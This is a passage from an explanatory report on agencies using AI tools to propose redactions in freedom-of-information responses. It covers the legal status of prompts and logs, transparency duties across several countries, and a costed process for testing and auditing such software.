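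In its January letter, the department describes its review and redaction as manual. Its instructions to reviewers, the *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), describe a modest role for software. The review platform highlighted names from a confidential list of victims, and reviewers decided what to redact. The protocol warned that the highlighting could miss misspelled names or pick out people who were not victims, and that it did not work on spreadsheets or images. Matching names against a list does not require a language model. However, the protocol is dated 4 January, so it may not describe how staff prepared the December releases.

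It also told reviewers not to redact Epstein's email addresses. A hurried lawyer, or a tool set to remove every email address, could still have redacted one. A victim's name could have been left unredacted because the highlighting missed it or a reviewer overlooked the highlight. Only a record of who or what applied each redaction, and who checked each page, would show which happened.

Phang may get part of that record. In a separate ruling on 9 November, Sullivan refused to let the department delay handing over its administrative record. Jana reports that he made the department responsible for identifying the material it had relied on, so that neither Phang nor the court would have to search for it. He set a deadline of 1 December.

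The list attached to Collier's declaration contained 21 items. Kelty (2026), in *DOJ's 'strangest' Epstein response blows hole in Todd Blanche's defense*, quotes Michael Popok, a lawyer and podcaster, who said half of them were already public. He said the list omitted internal communications about what staff had redacted or flagged. He also said Collier had not sworn the declaration under penalty of perjury, although the day before, Raw Story had described it as sworn. According to Raw Story's *Buried detail in Trump DOJ's Epstein declaration renders it 'worthless'* (2026), he later added that the list left out nine training videos. These are a commentator's criticisms, and the court has not adopted them. But if staff learned from the videos what to redact, the videos seem to belong in the record.

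### Should the software's logs be evidence?

When a court reviews a decision on the administrative record, the case for including an AI tool's instructions in that record is strong. Because the Justice Department published its protocol, anyone can see that redacting Epstein's email address violated the final instructions. A prompt serves much the same function as that protocol when software proposes the redactions. If an agency prompted a model to apply the pre-2019 test for business information, a court could find the legal error without understanding how the model works.

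Other records could be useful too:

| Record | What it could reveal | What it could not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The test the agency told the software to apply | How the model interpreted that test |
| Model version and settings | Which system to use in a repeat test | That a repeat test would give the same answers |
| Confidence scores | Which redactions the software rated as doubtful | That a doubtful redaction was wrong |
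| Override log | When an officer rejected a suggestion, and how long she took | That she was right |

Overrides deserve particular attention when the software labels a sentence releasable and an officer withholds it anyway. The officer may have found a good reason in the decision file, or may have wanted to avoid embarrassing a colleague. The log cannot show which, but a judge could use it to decide which withholdings to ask about.

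Logs could also make private inspection more practical. Faced with 5,000 redactions, a judge could read the 50 with the lowest confidence scores and another 50 chosen at random. The low-scoring redactions would be a good place to find mistakes, and the random sample would show roughly how common mistakes were. If ten of the random 50 were unjustified, then probably between 10% and 34% of all the redactions were too, or roughly 500 to 1,700. That would be a good reason to order the department to redo the review.

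An ordinary FOIA case has no administrative record of this kind, because the judge decides afresh whether the agency may withhold the information. The logs would mainly be useful for testing the agency's declarations. If an official swore that staff had carefully considered every passage, a log showing 5,000 approvals in an afternoon would be strong evidence that they had not.

Courts probably should not demand logs in every case. Logs would add little to a dispute about one phone number, and preparing them would take time that agencies could use to answer requests. Courts have a much stronger reason to demand them if the agency gives identical reasons for withholding very different passages, or if a redaction contradicts the agency's published instructions. Human reviewers can make these mistakes too, but when an agency has used software, the logs may show how many other records have the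 same problem.

### Keeping the logs secret

An agency might argue that a model's suggestions are deliberative, like a junior official's draft. In a 2019 case about a scallop fishery, the D.C. Circuit held that privileged deliberative documents are not part of the administrative record unless there are signs of bad faith or improper behaviour. If courts treated software suggestions the same way, challengers could find it very hard to discover that an agency had used AI.

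The deliberative process privilege protects candour, but the prospect of publication will not make a model's advice more timid. A better reason to protect a suggestion that an officer rejected is that the public might mistake it for the agency's reasons. The officer's own comments in the log would have the strongest claim to protection.

A standing prompt is harder to withhold under the deliberative process privilege because it sets out how the software should handle future cases. US courts generally do not let agencies use the privilege to hide their "working law", the rules they actually apply. An early draft of the prompt might still be privileged.

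A supplier might object that its product is a trade secret. In 2019, the Supreme Court changed the test for withholding business information in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop received from food stamps, and the Court let the government withhold the figures because shops normally kept them private and the government had promised to do so too. A software company could make a similar argument about its code or how it calculates confidence scores, especially if its contract promised secrecy.

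But Exemption 4 covers only information the agency obtained from someone outside the federal government. The FOI manager's prompt and the record of what an officer clicked are the agency's own information. It is less clear whether the exemption covers instructions the supplier built into the product. Even when Exemption 4 applies, the foreseeable harm standard applies too.

Law enforcement agencies might claim the exemption for investigative techniques instead. That claim could be justified if a prompt listed the signs that identify an informant. It is less convincing for an instruction to black out home phone numbers, because deciding what to release is not a way of investigating crime.

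The logs may also contain the sentences that the agency withheld. The agency could black these out and release the times, labels and officers' actions. If the court needed more, a judge could read the rest in private or let the requester's lawyers inspect it on condition that they kept it confidential.

No court, tribunal or information commissioner appears to have ruled yet on whether an agency may rely on AI to make its redactions. A reviewer who reviews the redactions afresh can avoid the question, and requesters often don't know that an agency used AI. *Phang* may not settle it either, unless the record shows that AI did more than store and highlight documents. A request for the logs could lead to a ruling sooner. If an agency refused to release its prompts and the requester appealed, the reviewer would have to decide whether the public can see them, even if nobody had proved that the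 software made a mistake.

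## What safeguards are required or proposed?

Australia, Britain and the United States appear to have no law specifically for software that proposes redactions. The ordinary FOI duties apply whatever tools an agency uses. Newer rules on automated decisions cover some requests, and regulators have begun to give advice. Most reform proposals are about benefits, care and immigration, so it isn't always clear whether they would cover a refusal to release records.

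### Rules that already bind agencies

Section 8 of Australia's FOI Act requires agencies to publish their "operational information", such as the rules, guidelines and practices that help them make decisions or recommendations affecting the public. Refusing an FOI request affects the requester's right of access, so a department that gave its staff rules for using redaction software would probably have to publish them.

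Section 10 gives agencies a reason to comply, because an agency must not disadvantage someone by applying an unpublished rule or practice if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about it. Suppose the transport department's search tool cannot read scanned documents. If the resident had known this, she could have asked for the paper inspection file by name. Section 10 might help her get a second search, but she would first have to find out about this limitation.

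A separate duty under Australia's Privacy Act begins on 10 December 2026. According to OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), an agency must cover its use of a computer program in its privacy policy if:

- the program makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it
- the decision could significantly affect an individual's rights or interests
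- the program uses personal information about that individual.

The first condition covers programs that only make recommendations, if the recommendation is a key factor in a person's decision. For example, it covers a spreadsheet that scores callers to a crisis hotline to decide whom to help first, but not one that calculates a caller's age from a date of birth. By that test, a tool that proposes redactions would probably qualify and one that removes duplicate emails would not.

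The third condition excludes many information requests from the duty. Like the British rules on automated decisions, it matters mainly when the records are about the requester or another named person.

Even then, the agency has to describe only the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. The OAIC notes that the duty gives people no right to be told about a particular decision, ask how the program works or contest the result. Western Australia has had a stricter rule for its own public bodies since 1 July 2026. When they use personal information to automate significant decisions about people, they must notify those people, explain the process on request and let them ask for human intervention.

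Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but not British Columbia. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that decide alone. Refusing an information request affects a legal right, so the directive probably covers the redaction tools that three federal departments are designing. A department must assess a system's likely impact before using it, publish the assessment, notify the people affected and explain decisions to them. For high-impact systems, a person must make the final decision.

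In the United States, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI and provide human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The memo's list of uses presumed to be high-impact doesn't include redacting records, so an agency could decide that its FOIA tool isn't high-impact. A requester could not sue to enforce the memo.

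Australian agencies must follow a similar government policy on AI, updated in December 2025. Chaney's *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026) describes the policy's main requirements as an impact assessment, an accountable official for each use and an internal register. These requirements should cover a redaction tool that uses a language model. But the policy is not legislation, and Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, cites research suggesting that some agencies do not comply with it.

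### What regulators advise

The OAIC updated its guidelines on publishing operational information in July 2026. Ministers and agencies must "have regard to" the OAIC's FOI guidelines, according to its *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines*. This requirement gives the guidelines more weight than ordinary advice but does not make them binding.

Under OAIC's *Part 13 Information Publication Scheme*, agencies should treat information about AI that supports their decisions as operational information. They should publish the types of system they use, the kinds of decisions involved and any policies on when to use them. This duty does not cover AI that only organises an agency's records and does not affect the public. That distinction is hard to apply to information requests. For example, software that tags emails as newsletters only organises records, but it affects the requester if an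 FOI officer leaves the tagged emails out of a search.

Agencies will not usually have to publish a system's rules or algorithms. When the OAIC consulted on draft guidelines, the Attorney-General's Department (2026) warned that technical details could raise concerns about intellectual property, national security and fraud, and the final guidelines list the same concerns. Audit reports and procedures for recording individual cases also do not usually count as operational information. An agency could therefore follow the guidelines without publishing how often its redaction tool makes mistakes.

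The update followed a review in October 2025, in which the OAIC searched the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. Four (17%) disclosed that they did so, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on automation.

An agency that has the power to automate decisions but doesn't use it has nothing to disclose, so the 17% is not a compliance rate. The OAIC did not ask the agencies whether they used automation, but it searched other sources and found signs of undisclosed use at only two. One agency said in its AI statement what it did not use AI for, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The review would probably have missed an FOI redaction tool, because it started from statutes that authorise automated decisions and the FOI Act is not one of them.

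Regulators have written more about requesters' use of AI than about agencies' use. OAIC's *Part 3 Processing and deciding FOI requests* (2025) advises that a bot cannot make a valid request unless a person or organisation is behind it. In Britain, most of the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* is about long or inaccurate requests written with AI. The ICO thinks AI could improve redaction tools, but adds only that staff would need to be confident that "information is not being improperly withheld", without explaining how they could become confident.

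The ICO's advice on prompts is more useful to requesters. If staff use AI for work and the tool keeps their prompts, those prompts are recorded information under the British Act, and the public body must search the tool when a request covers them. A British resident could ask for the instructions behind a set of redactions, although the body could claim an exemption. The ICO must also prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the law firm Burges Salmon expected later in 2026. That code will cover personal data, so it may not help someone who has asked for an engineer's advice.

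The most demanding advice comes from New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman, in a letter to a member of the public, *The OIA and algorithm-based decision-making* (2026). In it, an adviser wrote that agencies should keep a clear record of the instructions they give an AI system. People have a right to see the internal rules behind decisions that affect them personally, and to learn the actual reasons for those decisions. If AI helped a person make the decision, the agency would probably have to explain what part it played. An agency that cannot explain a decision may not persuade the Ombudsman that it was sound.

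The letter covers government decisions generally, not refusals of information requests specifically, and it is not a formal ruling. But the Ombudsman also investigates those refusals, so the letter is a good guide to the questions an agency would face.

### What reformers want

In recommendation 17.1, the Robodebt inquiry asked the Australian government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how their systems worked, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. In recommendation 17.2, the inquiry called for a body to monitor automated decisions.

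The government accepted both. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public until January 2025 and was still developing the framework in May 2026. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has made the framework one of five priorities for AI safety. The framework may not cover information requests, since both the recommendation and the department refer to government *services*.

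On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney MP introduced a private member's bill to put the two recommendations into law. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, have people oversee high-risk decisions and be able to override them, and provide fast reviews. Private members' bills rarely pass without government support.

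Her earlier policy paper defines automated decisions to include any that software "materially" influences. It also counts complex decisions and those with little human oversight as potentially high-risk. If the law used those definitions, it would probably cover a redaction tool for advice, and might treat the tool as high-risk if officers approved its suggestions in seconds.

Chaney's main example is a tool that has set older Australians' level of home care since November 2025. Human assessors met each person and entered the data, but could not change the result even when they thought it was wrong. The department had received 834 requests for internal review by the time a Senate inquiry examined the tool. According to Chaney, the government later allowed people to correct results, but only "clearly incorrect" ones. An FOI officer would need wider authority, because many exemption decisions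 are arguable without being clearly wrong.

In its *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines* (2026), the Law Council of Australia asked for each agency to list the highly discretionary powers it will not automate. The OAIC's final guidelines do not include this. The Law Council also wants legislation to require a suitability assessment before an agency uses a system, as well as regular audits and a full record of how the system reached each decision.

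The UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* would require public bodies to assess the impact of such systems and meet transparency standards. Lord Clement-Jones sponsored the private member's bill, which began in the 2024–26 session.

American proposals deal more directly with information requests. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study* (2025) summarises an article by Ronald Capaldi, who wants the algorithms that agencies use on FOIA requests to be audited and their use explained publicly. He also wants the trade secrets exemption clarified so that agencies cannot use it to hide procedures developed by contractors. The FOIA Advisory Committee, which advises the US National Archives, recommended in 2020 that the government promote research into AI for finding records and separating sensitive material, but this recommendation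 was about developing tools rather than controlling them.

### A process that would meet the duties

The transport department could meet its existing duties, and go some way beyond them, with the following steps:

| Step | Duty or purpose it serves | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name an authorised officer to decide | Only certain people may refuse a request | Yes in Australia; US agencies must name those responsible |
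| Limit what the software may do for each exemption | Officials must not fetter their discretion | No law requires written limits |
| Test the software on the department's own records | Each decision needs a sound basis | Not under FOI law; Canada's directive requires testing |
| Measure leaks and over-redaction separately | Protecting third parties and the right of access | No |
| Have an officer make findings on harm or the public interest | US harm standard; Australian and British public interest tests | Yes, where those tests apply |
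| Log each suggestion and decision | Giving the real reasons and proving them on review | The reasons, but not the log |
| Tell the requester about the software | A fair chance to challenge the decision | Not for most FOI decisions |
| Check samples of past decisions | Finding mistakes that nobody appeals | No |
| Correct the same mistake in other responses | The right of access | Generally only for records under review |

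The department should test the software before it decides what the software may do. Suppose it takes 2,000 passages from old requests and has two experienced officers label them afresh, because the original redactions may have been wrong. They find 300 exempt passages, and the software produces these results:

| | Private details | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt passages | 200 | 100 |
| Exempt passages missed | 4 (2%) | 11 (11%) |
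| Releasable passages wrongly flagged | 20 | 150 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 9% | 63% |

The software labelled about 91% of the passages correctly overall, but most of its flags for advice were wrong. On these results, the department could reasonably let it propose redactions for phone numbers and addresses, but for advice it should only highlight passages for an officer to read. Because the sample is fairly small, the true share of private details that the software misses could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, so someone should still check the unflagged text for names.

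When the officer comes to the engineer's recommendation, the software could prevent her from saving a redaction until she has filled in three boxes: the decision the advice relates to, the date of that decision, and the harm she expects from release. In Australia or Britain, she would also record how she weighed the public interest. The department could link each box to the document or person that supplied the evidence. For home phone numbers, it could use a standard finding that a manager has approved, as long as the officer checks for exceptions.

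The log would include these boxes. It should also record the software's suggestion, instructions and version, as well as who made the decision and when. If a contractor runs the software, the contract should give the department a right to these records. An Australian agency may have to publish some of the information its contractor holds if the contract entitles the agency to a copy.

The notice to the resident could be short: "Software suggested 14 of the 22 redactions in these emails. An officer checked each one and made the final decision. You can ask us for the instructions we gave the software." The department should send this only if it is true. A general statement on the department's website would take less work, but it would not tell the resident which redactions to question.

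After that, an officer who had not worked on the original requests could check a random sample every three months, including passages the software did not flag. Suppose she finds that the software has labelled measurements of cracks as advice. She can see from the log that it used the same instruction for 1,200 redactions in 310 responses. At two minutes each, someone could check them all in 40 hours, and the department could send corrected copies to everyone affected.

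FOI laws generally neither require agencies to reopen closed requests in this way nor prevent them from doing so. In Australia, the Act leaves agencies free to release information outside the formal process.

### Would the safeguards cost too much?

Agencies with large backlogs may object that all this checking would use up the time the software saves. Suppose that, after allowing for the officer's review of each redaction, the software still saves three hours on each of 400 requests a year, or 1,200 hours. The extra safeguards might take:

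- **Testing:** two officers × 2,000 passages × 2 minutes = 133 hours
- **Sampling:** four samples × 200 passages × 5 minutes = 67 hours
- **Correcting one repeated mistake:** 40 hours

The total is 240 hours, or a fifth of the time saved. The department would also have to pay for the log, though software can record most of it automatically.

The objection is much stronger for a small public body. If it received only 40 requests a year, the software would save it 120 hours, which is less time than testing would take. Several small bodies could share a test, but the results might not apply equally well to all their records. They may do better to use AI only for tasks such as removing duplicates, and leave redaction to staff.

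Telling requesters about the software could also lead to more appeals. In her paper, Chaney accepts that many reviews could burden the government, and suggests that some low-risk uses may not need review rights. Agencies cannot remove the appeal rights that FOI laws give, but they could tell requesters more about each redaction. A resident who knows that an officer checked the decision file may be less likely to appeal than one who receives a stock phrase. Nobody appears to have tested whether the notice would increase or reduce appeals overall, so an agency could try it on half of its requests first.

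The Attorney-General's Department was concerned that agencies would have to publish the same information under both privacy and FOI law. The OAIC's final guidelines largely address this concern by letting agencies link to a privacy policy or AI statement that already contains the information. Publishing technical details is a harder problem, but an agency could show a test report and its instructions to an independent auditor even if it had good reason not to publish them.

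Some delay is unavoidable, because an officer may need several days to establish when the head of roads made a decision. The department does not have to withhold everything else in the meantime, since the OAIC guidelines on deciding requests already provide for giving access in stages. It could release the inspection findings first, so the resident would know about the cracked bearings while the officer was still considering the engineer's advice.
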